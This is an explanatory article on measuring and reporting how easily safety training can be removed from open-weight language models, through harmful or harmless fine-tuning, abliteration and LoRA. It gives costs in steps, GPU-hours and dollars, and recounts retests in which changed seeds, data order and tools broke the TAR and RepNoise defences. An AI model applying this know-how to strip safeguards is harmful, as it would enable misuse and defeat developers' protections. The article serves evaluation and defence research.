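# Measuring and reporting how easily safeguards can be removed from open-weight AI models

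## What tampering is and why ordinary safety scores do not measure it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train such models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. But this training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can alter them until the model stops refusing. Before release, a developer can measure how much work that takes, in training steps, hours of computing or dollars, and publish the result beside the model's mathematics and coding scores.

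*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, uses "open-weight" rather than the common term "open source" because most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, neither of which is needed for tampering. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never make the model closed again.

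### Weights, refusals and filters

A language model is a very large arithmetic function. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses large tables of numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which a program adjusts them to better predict each next token in an enormous body of text. After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse any kind of request.

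Refusals come from a later and much smaller round of training. Developers collect requests, harmful ones among them, together with the answers they want, and continue training on those pairs. They also use reinforcement learning, which makes responses more probable when human raters or automatic graders score them highly. Any such further training of an existing model is fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write its basic form as a search for the change in weights Δθ that minimises

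$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the existing weights, u for a user's request, s for any standing instructions, a for the wanted answer, and m for the number of examples. The procedure shifts the weights until the wanted answers become more probable. The formula is the same whether or not the wanted answer is a refusal, so the procedure that puts refusals in will also take them out. Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but Qi and colleagues undid most of it with a hundred or fewer. They concluded that the original training had changed the model only fairly superficially.

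Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences now available because it aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, whereas a model that only refuses to share that knowledge still contains it.

Companies that keep their weights private have further protection outside the model. They run it on their own computers, where separate programs screen each request and answer, and staff can close the accounts of abusers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without those programs. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can trivially switch it off. The developer also can't fix a mistake in copies people have already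 downloaded. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count.

### The classes of tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the intermediate values it computes while processing text (its internal activations), in a way that weakens its safeguards. The usage follows Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. A jailbreak is something else: it leaves the model alone and relies on a cleverly worded prompt. The main classes of tampering are:

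- harmful fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of compliance with harmful requests;
- harmless fine-tuning, which is further training for some legitimate purpose that happens to erode the refusals;
- changes to internal activations, which suppress refusal directly and need no further training of the model.

The best-known technique in the last class is called "abliteration", and a user can write the change permanently into the weights. Casper and colleagues list other operations that can impair safety, including compressing a model and merging it with another. Researchers have so far focused on fine-tuning.

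Qi and colleagues measured the effects of fine-tuning on both harmful and harmless data. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 to 5, and they counted the share that received the worst grade. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, that share rose from 0.3 percent before fine-tuning to 50 percent after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples and 80 percent after fifty. A single pass over a widely used set of harmless instructions raised it from the original 0.3 percent to 16.1 percent. A business that adapts a model to its own customers could cause such a change without noticing.

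Newer models behave in much the same way as those three-year-old ones. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including members of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost its abilities along with its refusals is of little use to an attacker. For every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless data again raised harmfulness. The one attack on internal activations had comparatively mild effects on models of seven to eight billion parameters, but this is little evidence about the effects of abliteration, a different technique in the same class.

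### The units

Researchers measure how much training tampering takes in several units. A training example is one item of training text, which in this field usually means a request paired with an answer. Examples differ in length, so some researchers count tokens instead. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a batch as the set of examples used in one training iteration. In each iteration, or step, the program processes one batch, calculates which direction each weight should move, and moves them all slightly. The number of steps is therefore the number of examples, times the number of passes over them, divided by the batch size. Qi and colleagues' smallest attack on Llama 2 made five passes over ten examples that fitted in a single batch, so it took five steps.

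A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip people use to train and run these models. Eight processors working for three hours use 24 GPU-hours. The unit does not account for the type of processor, and a recent one does far more work in an hour than an old one.

Many attacks use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheaper way to fine-tune. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each table. As *BaLoRA* (2026) restates the method, a table θ₀ with k rows and d columns, which would turn an input x into θ₀x, now gives

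$$y = \theta_0 x + BAx$$

where B has k rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r, the rank, is much smaller than k or d. The saving is easy to work out. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 holds 16 million weights; at rank 8 the addition holds 64,000, or 0.4 percent as many. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning and a third of the processor memory. When training ends, the user can add BA to θ₀ once and for all. The result is an ordinary set of weights, the same size as before and just as fast to run, so the people who download it need not know that LoRA had any part in making it.

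### Testing the released model and testing a modified one

A release document is the model card, system card or technical report that a developer publishes with a model. It describes the model's training, in varying detail, and gives its scores on standard tests. The safety score is usually a refusal rate, which is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model declines. Some documents instead report the attack success rate, which is the share that the model answers.

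In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that accompanied gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice. They object that developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, used the released version's refusals to estimate possible harm, although a determined attacker would fine-tune the model first. OpenAI had an interest in presenting its own release as more careful, but Che and colleagues had made the same criticism months earlier and noted that Meta reported no tampering tests for Llama 2 or Llama 3.

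Harder testing with prompts may not close the gap. Che and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot search all possible prompts (there are vastly more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe), so the worst answer they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can give. To compare prompting with tampering, they applied eight published methods for suppressing knowledge of dangerous biology to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then gave each resulting model a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, first without any attack, then under five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. The table shows the share of correct answers for the original model and for three of the methods, with the most effective attack of each type.

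| Suppression method | Untouched | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The three methods look equally good on the untouched models. Representation Rerouting also looks excellent under prompt attacks, but tampering brings back nearly everything it suppressed. Erasure of Language Memory starts with the lowest score and ends with the highest. Only Tamper Attack Resistance withstands tampering, but it badly damages the model. The model's conversation score falls from 0.78 to 0.12, and it often has trouble writing fluently.

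This experiment tested suppressed knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues' results suggest something similar for refusals. A model's harmfulness score before tampering had almost no bearing on its score afterwards. The base version of Mistral-7B started at 0.31 and the instruction-tuned version at 0.64. After the worst attack on each model, these two and all the others of that size without a special defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

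A refusal rate is still useful because it describes how the model behaves for people who run it unmodified. A low rate on harmful requests also shows that there are few refusals for tampering to remove. A high rate does not show how easily the safeguard can be removed, because it is compatible with a safeguard that fails after five training steps or one that survives five thousand.

### Removal, ability and harm

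Even a test on a modified model can mislead readers who don't distinguish between how much it costs to remove the refusals, how much dangerous ability then appears, and how much harm follows in the world. Suppose that removing the refusals costs a dollar for a small model and ten thousand dollars for a very large one. The small model's refusals are easier to remove, but the large model may still be the more dangerous release if it has extensive knowledge of virology and the small one has almost none.

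Two kinds of figure could be published, removal cost and the post-attack score. Removal cost is the lowest cost, among the attacks tried, of raising harmful compliance to a stated level while the model keeps a stated share of its general ability. The post-attack score is the highest harmfulness that any of the attacks reached within a fixed budget, under the same limit on lost ability. Both measure how easily safeguards can be removed. The post-attack score also gives some indication of the model's dangerous ability if the grader marks how specific and convincing the answers are, as well as whether the model gave any.

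A model's willingness to give harmful help is easy to confuse with its ability to do so. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one long-form biology test because it refused to answer, but a model that knew no biology would also have scored zero. High compliance can likewise be mistaken for ability. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on a pilot benchmark by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reports that two models deliberately stripped of their safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Those percentages measure compliance rather than "uplift", which the commentary defines as what a response adds to the information a person could have gathered from public sources. It notes that confident nonsense adds nothing and that stripping can degrade a model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a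 model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. They cite evidence that the gap widens as models grow. If so, removing safeguards would become more dangerous with each larger generation of models even if it became no easier, and measuring only the difficulty of removal would miss this.

Harm depends on many factors that laboratory tests of the weights cannot settle. Tse and colleagues include who has access and what they intend, where people deploy the model, and how well a society can absorb the damage. They also ask what a release adds to the tools already in circulation. Removal cost is especially hard to interpret because one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for people without that skill to download. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports thousands of these altered versions on Hugging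 Face, a site where developers share models. If removing the safeguards costs a thousand dollars, then only the first team has to pay it, and later users need only download the altered model and have a machine able to run it.

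## Choosing the unit: examples, training steps, GPU-hours or dollars

Each time testers tamper with a model, they learn how many resources the attack used and how harmful the model became. Removal cost and the post-attack score are two ways to summarize those results as a single number, and both need a unit for measuring resources. Researchers have not agreed on which unit to use. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computing and effort as competing measures, and the choice can change which of two attacks appears to use fewer resources.

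### Two readings of one curve

Write θ for the released weights, A for the set of attacks that the testers tried, c(a) for the cost of attack a, and θₐ for the weights after that attack. H is harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, U is the score on a test of general ability, and δ is the capability limit, expressed as the largest share of that score the model may lose. The removal cost for a harmfulness level h is

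$$C(h) = \min_{a \in A}\ \{\, c(a)\ :\ H(\theta_a) \ge h,\ \ U(\theta_a) \ge (1-\delta)\,U(\theta) \,\}$$

and the post-attack score for a budget b is

$$S(b) = \max_{a \in A}\ \{\, H(\theta_a)\ :\ c(a) \le b,\ \ U(\theta_a) \ge (1-\delta)\,U(\theta) \,\}$$

Suppose testers set δ at 0.1 and try four attacks. The first uses 1 GPU-hour and brings harmfulness to 0.3, the second uses 10 and reaches 0.6, and the third uses 100 and reaches 0.9. The fourth reaches 0.95 with only 5 GPU-hours but destroys a third of the model's general ability, which is more than δ allows, so it doesn't count. A graph of the highest harmfulness reached against GPU-hours used is then a staircase with steps up at 1, 10 and 100. The post-attack score for a budget is the height of the staircase at that budget, so S(50) is 0.6. The removal cost for a level of harmfulness is the number of GPU-hours at which the staircase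 first reaches that level, so C(0.5) is 10 GPU-hours and C(0.9) is 100. A single score or removal cost gives only one point on the staircase. Publishing the score for every budget, or the removal cost for every level, would give the whole staircase, because the removal cost for h is within b exactly when the post-attack score for b is at least h.

In the TamperBench tests, undefended models of seven to eight billion parameters all ended up almost equally harmful after the attacks, but the effort needed to remove their safeguards might still differ a lot. If no attack reaches the chosen level of harmfulness, there is no figure for that effort to report. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define the effort as the smallest number of training steps, over a family of attacks, that brings the model's average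 error on the attacker's data down to a chosen threshold, with an optional limit on lost ability. They set the number to infinity if no attack reaches the threshold. That works in a theorem, but a test can't show that the number is infinite, because testers eventually stop. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) stopped their longest attacks after 10,000 steps. If a safeguard still holds at that point, the testers know only that removing it with those attacks takes more than 10,000 steps.

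Testing another attack can lower the measured effort needed to remove safeguards or raise the post-attack score, but never the reverse. Both figures therefore tend to make the model look more resistant than it is, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that other attacks would probably have elicited more from their model.

Many published figures give the length of the whole training run, not the amount of training needed to remove the safeguard. Researchers often fix that length in advance and report it even if the safeguard failed early on. When O'Brien and colleagues tabulated earlier attacks, they warned that some runs had continued much longer than success required. Finding the minimum means pausing the training at intervals to test the model. The tests take time, and the result is only as precise as the interval between them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, found it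 impractical to run their full harmfulness tests at every step, so they scored the answers the model produced during training instead. The step counts that Rosati and colleagues report are all multiples of 25, which suggests they tested every 25 steps.

### Examples, steps and tokens

The number of examples measures how much material an attacker has to collect or write. If an attack needs only ten examples, getting the material is no obstacle. The number is a poor measure of computing, because the same ten examples take about a thousand times as much arithmetic on a model with a thousand times as many parameters. It also leaves out the length and quality of the examples and how many passes the attacker makes over them. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which the contents of the data greatly changed the strength of the attack.

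What counts as an example depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a request with a written answer. In reinforcement learning, the attacker supplies only the requests, and a separate program scores the model's replies. Feng and colleagues regard not having to supply answers as a major practical advantage. A hundred reinforcement learning examples take less writing than a hundred fine-tuning examples, but the attacker also needs the scoring program.

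Researchers in this field most often report steps, but a step count means little without the batch size and the length of the text. In O'Brien and colleagues' table of earlier attacks, Łucki and colleagues trained for up to 3,000 steps with one example in each batch, while Tamirisa and colleagues trained for up to 500 steps with as many as 128 examples in each. The longest run by Łucki and colleagues therefore had six times as many steps but processed only 3,000 examples, compared with 64,000 for Tamirisa and colleagues if their longest run used their largest batch size.

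Text length matters as much. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack processed 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps, or about 30,500 tokens a step. When they pretrained the same models, they used about 4.2 million tokens a step. At that batch size, the attack would have taken 73 steps. The amount of text and arithmetic would have been the same, but so few updates to the weights would probably have had a different effect.

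The number of steps also depends on how far each one moves the weights. Rosati and colleagues work through a toy model with a single weight, in which every step of size γ multiplies the remaining error by (1 − γ)². Cutting the error from ℓ to ε then takes

$$\left\lceil \frac{\log(\ell/\epsilon)}{-2\log(1-\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. To cut the error to a hundredth, the formula gives 230 steps at a step size of 0.01 and 22 steps at 0.1. Attackers of real models can't enlarge the steps indefinitely, because training becomes unstable and the model loses abilities, but they have a good deal of room. A removal cost in steps should therefore be the minimum over several step sizes.

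A developer could even raise the step count without making the model any safer. Part of a language model works by multiplying numbers from two tables of weights. If someone multiplies every entry in one table by a constant and divides every entry in the other by the same constant, the products and the model's answers stay the same. However, further training then changes the two tables at different relative speeds. Rosati and colleagues did this to a model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on unfiltered text. They then fine-tuned it on questions that stand in for dangerous biology and recorded when it first answered 60 percent of them correctly. The median over three runs rose from 125 steps to 225. A model trained on filtered text took 150. The rescaling removed nothing from the unfiltered model but made it look more resistant than the filtered one instead of less.

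Rosati and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering itself may give little protection. Their runs lasted at most 293 steps, against 10,000 in the study they dispute, so the result is stronger evidence about steps as a unit than about filtering. It also shows why the minimum in the first formula matters, because an attacker can rescale the tables too, in a single pass without training, and testers who include that attack will get the lower number.

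A token count doesn't depend on batch size or text length. It still counts repeated text along with new text, so the 305 million tokens were two passes over a collection half that size. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The great advantage of tokens over examples or steps is that multiplying them by the number of parameters gives a good estimate of the amount of computation.

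### GPU-hours

GPU-hours measure how much computing time an attacker has to rent. They also allow comparison between kinds of training whose steps differ greatly. Each step of reinforcement learning, for example, includes the time the model takes to write answers and another program takes to score them. Feng and colleagues trained three models in separate attacks, using 100 steps of reinforcement learning in one and 500 steps of supervised fine-tuning in the other. The table gives the hours each attack took on an H200, a recent Nvidia GPU.

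| Model | Reinforcement learning, 100 steps | Supervised fine-tuning, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-7B | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.83 | 1.83 |

Reinforcement learning takes a fifth as many steps but at least as many GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues' list of earlier attacks contains a larger reversal. Huang and colleagues ran 2,000 steps of LoRA in 0.38 hours on an A100, while Gong and colleagues needed 1.08 hours for 195 steps of full fine-tuning on an A800, a version of the same chip for the Chinese market. The LoRA run had ten times as many steps but took about a third of the time, though differences in model size and text length may account for some of that.

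The number of GPU-hours an attack takes depends on the type of processor and how efficiently people use it. O'Brien and colleagues put the peak rate of an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second and measured 558 trillion in their own pretraining, a utilisation of 56 percent. Less careful engineers need more GPU-hours on the same chip for the same attack. Researchers who report GPU-hours should name the processor and, if possible, give the number of operations, which doesn't depend on the hardware.

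GPU-hours also don't measure how many processors the attacker needs at once. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so someone with one H100 cannot make up for the missing memory by running it longer. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, and that well-resourced attackers therefore account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier.

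### From tokens to dollars

As a worked example, the table below describes the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of the training text. The first three rows come from the paper, and the other three are estimates calculated from them.

| Unit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 80,000 |
| Training steps | 10,000 |
| Tokens | about 300 million |
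| Operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| H100-hours | about 9 |
| Computing bill at $3 an hour | about $27 |

The estimate of operations uses a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token. To process a token, the program multiplies by each weight and adds the result, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about four more. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, that gives

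$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. An H100 at 40 percent of its peak rate performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it needs some 31,000 seconds, or just under 9 hours. The price of $3 an hour is an assumption. Rental rates vary between suppliers and change from month to month, but the bill stays between ten and a hundred dollars at any rate from about $1.20 to $11.

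The same researchers report two figures that can be used to check the rule. They report that pretraining one of their models on 550 billion tokens took 15,632 GPU-hours. The rule predicts about 11,300 at the speed they measured, so it can be too low by a quarter or more. The difference is probably due in large part to a memory-saving setting that makes the program repeat some calculations. They also report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s, each with roughly the same peak rate as an H100. They ran four attacks and don't specify whether the 17 hours covers one of them or all four. If it covers all four, each took 8.5 GPU-hours on average, very close to the estimate. If it covers one, each took 34 GPU-hours, or about $100 at $3 an hour.

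Casper and colleagues remark that even if a model withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The arithmetic supports the cost estimate, but minutes is optimistic for ten thousand steps, which would take more than an hour even if eight H100s shared the work perfectly. A thousand steps of the same kind would take one H100 about 50 minutes and cost less than $3. Raising tamper resistance tenfold, from one thousand steps to ten thousand, therefore adds about $24 to the attacker's computing bill.

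The cost is proportional to model size. The same 300 million tokens would take about 90 H100-hours on a 70-billion-parameter model, or roughly $265. Many recent large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, the amount of computation depends on the parameters used, but the attacker still needs enough memory for the whole model.

### What the computing bill leaves out

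Two published costs from 2023 have become standard references. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat for under $200. Zhan and colleagues did the same to GPT-4, a closed model that they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, for under $245, most of which was spent on writing the training data. Removal costs have fallen since, so neither figure is a guide to current prices. The second is still useful because it includes the cost of data as well as computing.

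Data can cost far more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code and expertise to run thousands, so good training text is the more likely bottleneck. They took their attack text from WMDP, a set of test questions and documents about hazardous science that cost over $200,000 to create. That is several thousand times the estimated computing bill, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the $200,000 also paid for the test questions and for subjects other than biology. O'Brien and colleagues guess that a high-quality collection would cost tens of thousands of dollars. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless documents.

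This applies to attackers who want to teach a model something it doesn't know. Attackers who only want to remove refusals need very little data, as the ten-example attack on Llama 2 showed, and Tse and colleagues cite work in which attackers didn't have to collect any. Also, only the first attacker has to pay for data. O'Brien and colleagues didn't pay $200,000 for WMDP, because its creators share the documents with researchers who register. A developer who counts data in the cost of removal should therefore say whether suitable data already exists. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether data is a meaningful obstacle.

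Labour is harder to price. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consists of ordinary users, who don't modify weights and rely on tools that others have made. Skilled developers, one tier up, can fine-tune with public tools on a single machine. Two working days of their time at an assumed $100 an hour would cost $1,600, about sixty times the $27 computing bill. Wages differ so much between countries, and between professionals and hobbyists, that working hours at a stated level of skill are more informative than a sum of money.

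The total should also include failed attempts. Even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in step size, length and training algorithm, and a safeguard may withstand some versions but not others. Suppose testers run fifty versions at $27 each and one succeeds. The formula for removal cost gives $27, because it counts only the cheapest success, but the testers spent $1,350 to find that version. The lower figure is right for an attacker who already knows what works, for instance from a published paper, and the higher one is right for an attacker who has to find out.

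A dollar figure on its own is close to meaningless. To make it usable, the developer has to give the type of processor, the number of hours, and the hourly rate and its date, and say whether the sum covers data, labour and failed runs. The developer should also report the number of tokens and the model's size, so that readers can recalculate the cost when rental rates change.

### The ceiling set by the base model

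Developers often publish two versions of a model: the finished assistant, and the base model as it was after pretraining, before anyone had trained it to refuse. An attacker who finds the assistant's refusals too hard to remove can start from the base model and teach it to follow instructions, leaving the refusals out. The cost of removing refusals can then never exceed the cost of that detour:

$$C_{\text{effective}}(h) = \min\{\, C(h),\ C_{\text{base}}(h) \,\}$$

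Feng and colleagues estimate the GPU time the detour takes from three projects that trained base models to follow instructions. The Allen Institute for AI used about 500 H100-hours and 940,000 examples for its 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used 1,024 H100-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, and Microsoft used 2,560 A100-hours for the 13-billion-parameter Orca. Feng and colleagues' own attacks on finished assistants took between 1.00 and 1.83 H200-hours. They conclude that the detour takes roughly 270 to 1,400 times as much GPU time. That range compares different processors and model sizes, but the closest match in size, between Tulu 3 and the attacks on Ministral-8B, also gives a ratio of about 270.

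The upper limit is low in dollars. At $3 per GPU-hour, 500 GPU-hours cost $1,500 and 2,560 cost $7,680. If a developer built refusals that took $50,000 of computing to remove but also published the base model, an attacker could start from the base model and would need to spend only a small part of that.

The true ceiling may be much lower still, because those three projects set out to build good general assistants, while an attacker may only need a model that complies. In the TamperBench tests, ordinary tampering left the base version of Mistral-7B about as harmful as the instruction-tuned one, apparently without needing hundreds of thousands of examples.

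A developer can remove this ceiling by withholding the base model, though this hurts the researchers and companies that build on it. An attacker can still turn to another developer's model if it is about as capable and its safeguards are easier to remove. When the safeguard is filtering, starting from the base model doesn't reduce the work of teaching the filtered knowledge, because the base model lacks it too.

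## Specifying the attacker the figure assumes

Removal cost is the minimum over A, the set of attacks the testers tried. Two teams could therefore test the same weights, with the same harmfulness level and capability limit, and publish very different costs because one tried more or better attacks. The number means little unless the reader knows which attacks A contained and what sort of person could carry them out.

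Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open-weight models should limit their claims to a stated attacker, as safe ratings do. A TL-15 rating from the testing company Underwriters Laboratories certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an expert with other tools or more time. The comparison somewhat understates the advantage of someone attacking a model, because a burglar has one safe and may get caught, while anyone who downloads a model can copy it and start again in private as often as they like.

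### What to specify

A developer first has to decide whether the figure concerns accidents or attacks. Qi and colleagues distinguish the average user, who may weaken a safeguard without meaning to, from the adversary who sets out to remove it. A safeguard that survives ordinary customisation is useful even if an expert can break it, provided the developer claims no more than that. For a deliberate attacker, the developer has to state:

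- the classes of attack, such as fine-tuning, changes to internal activations, or pruning, which deletes some of the weights;
- the budget for each attempt and for the whole search;
- the data available to the attacker, who may have harmful examples, only harmless ones, or the very text that the developer used to build the safeguard;
- the attacker's skill;
- the number of configurations that the testers searched, and how often they repeated each one;
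- whether the attacker knows how the safeguard works.

A configuration is one complete set of choices for a training run, including the data, the batch size, the step size and the rule for updating the weights. Testers can try only a few of the possible configurations. A novice with plenty of computing power can partly make up for a lack of skill by trying hundreds of them, while someone who understands the safeguard may need only one. Developers of safeguards usually publish their methods, and often their code, so it is sensible to assume that a serious attacker has read them.

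### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) was the only method that withstood tampering in Che and colleagues' experiment. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used it mainly to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The first step is to install a safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. It pushes the model's activations towards random noise whenever the model processes dangerous text. On WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, a model with only this safeguard scores 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, its average score rises to 62 percent.

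A second round of training is supposed to make the safeguard last. A program plays the attacker against the model, fine-tuning it for 64 steps. At intervals along the way, it measures how far the attack has succeeded. It then goes back to the weights as they were before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would succeed less. Tamirisa and colleagues repeat this 750 times. With θₐ again standing for the weights after attack a, the program searches for the weights θ that minimise

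$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[\,L_{\text{TR}}(\theta_a)\,\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average success of the simulated attacks, A_train. The second grows as the model gets worse at harmless text or processes it differently than before. The two λs set how much each term counts. Unlike ordinary safety training, which is based on how the model behaves now, the first term depends on what an attacker could turn the weights into.

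Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights θ would alter the attacked weights θₐ requires tracing its effects through every step of the attack, which may not be feasible. The program instead approximates the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights, calculates the correction the attacked model needs, and applies that correction to the original model.

Tamirisa and colleagues also had to choose how to measure success. They tried the obvious option, making the attacker's prediction error on dangerous text as large as possible, but the error rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack and then fell quickly as the attack recovered. They instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. By the end of training, the simulated attacks made no progress at any of their 64 steps.

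Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in the first version of their paper, according to Qi and colleagues, that the safeguard could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They had tested it against 28 attacks and reported good average results. All 28 used fine-tuning, so the claim didn't cover pruning or any other class of attack.

### The retest

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and Representation Noising (RepNoise), which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues proposed in 2024. RepNoise also pushes a model's activations on harmful material towards noise, but it aims to preserve refusals. Its developers reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. For both methods, Qi and colleagues downloaded the developers' protected models and mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers claimed the models could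 resist. They then changed one ordinary choice at a time.

| What changed | Safeguard | Original set-up | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the training data | RepNoise | Safeguard holds | At two of three step sizes, the worst of five runs is about as harmful as the unprotected model |
| Random seed | TAR | 25% to 45% correct on dangerous biology | Over 60% in the best of five runs, for each of three attacks |
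| Training program | RepNoise | Safeguard fails in some runs | Safeguard fails more consistently |
| Training settings | TAR | Attack sometimes fails | Attack succeeds consistently |
| Prompt format and reading of answers | TAR, first release | About 25% correct before any attack | Over 45% correct before any attack |

A program generates its random choices, including the order of the training examples, from a number called the random seed. The RepNoise developers' program didn't shuffle the examples, so every repetition gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published figures exactly with shuffling turned off. With shuffling on, those figures fell within the range of five new runs, but the range extended much further towards failure.

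An attacker who gets an unlucky order can simply run the attack again. If a single run succeeds with probability p and costs c, the attacker pays c/p on average before one works. An attack that costs $3 and works one time in five therefore costs about $15. Testers who stop early can easily miss such an attack, because the chance that n runs all fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an attack works one time in five, three runs will all fail 51 percent of the time. Even after five failures in five runs, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

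Averages hide successful attacks in a similar way. In the first version of the TAR paper, the main result for each subject was the mean score over all attacks. For biology, 20 of the 28 attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Suppose 27 attacks leave a model at 25 percent and one restores it to 70 percent. The mean is 26.6 percent, which looks like a nearly perfect defence. The post-attack score takes the maximum instead, because an attacker would use the attack that works.

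Both sets of safeguard developers had written their own fine-tuning code. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used public tool, the attacks generally became more reliable. An attacker who could only run standard software might therefore have attacked the safeguards more successfully than the experts who built them.

Knowledge of the defence also mattered. Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's error during fine-tuning of the TAR model and saw it surge in the first few steps. They suspected that the safeguard worked partly by making early training unstable, similar to the behaviour Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid with their measure of success. Qi and colleagues then found, without a large search, a configuration that kept training stable and largely restored the model's score. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that LoRA largely broke the safeguard, but they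 did not emphasise this in their claims. Leaving LoRA out of the assumed attacks would exclude many realistic attackers.

The retest also weakened the assumption that an attacker needs dangerous data. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on biology text that the safeguard was not meant to suppress, the model largely recovered the suppressed knowledge. They conclude that neither method had removed the information. The choice of harmless text seems to matter, though. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics, its score on dangerous biology rose only from 28 to 30 percent. A developer who tests one harmless dataset therefore can't assume that the safeguard would withstand fine-tuning on others.

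### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the order of the data mattered and traced the problem to a fault in their tests. They had set different random seeds, but a component of a public software library replaced them with its own default. The test attacks therefore used only data orders already used to train the safeguard. After correcting the fault, they repeated a 1,000-step attack in five different orders. All five attacks made little progress for about 500 steps, then their results varied.

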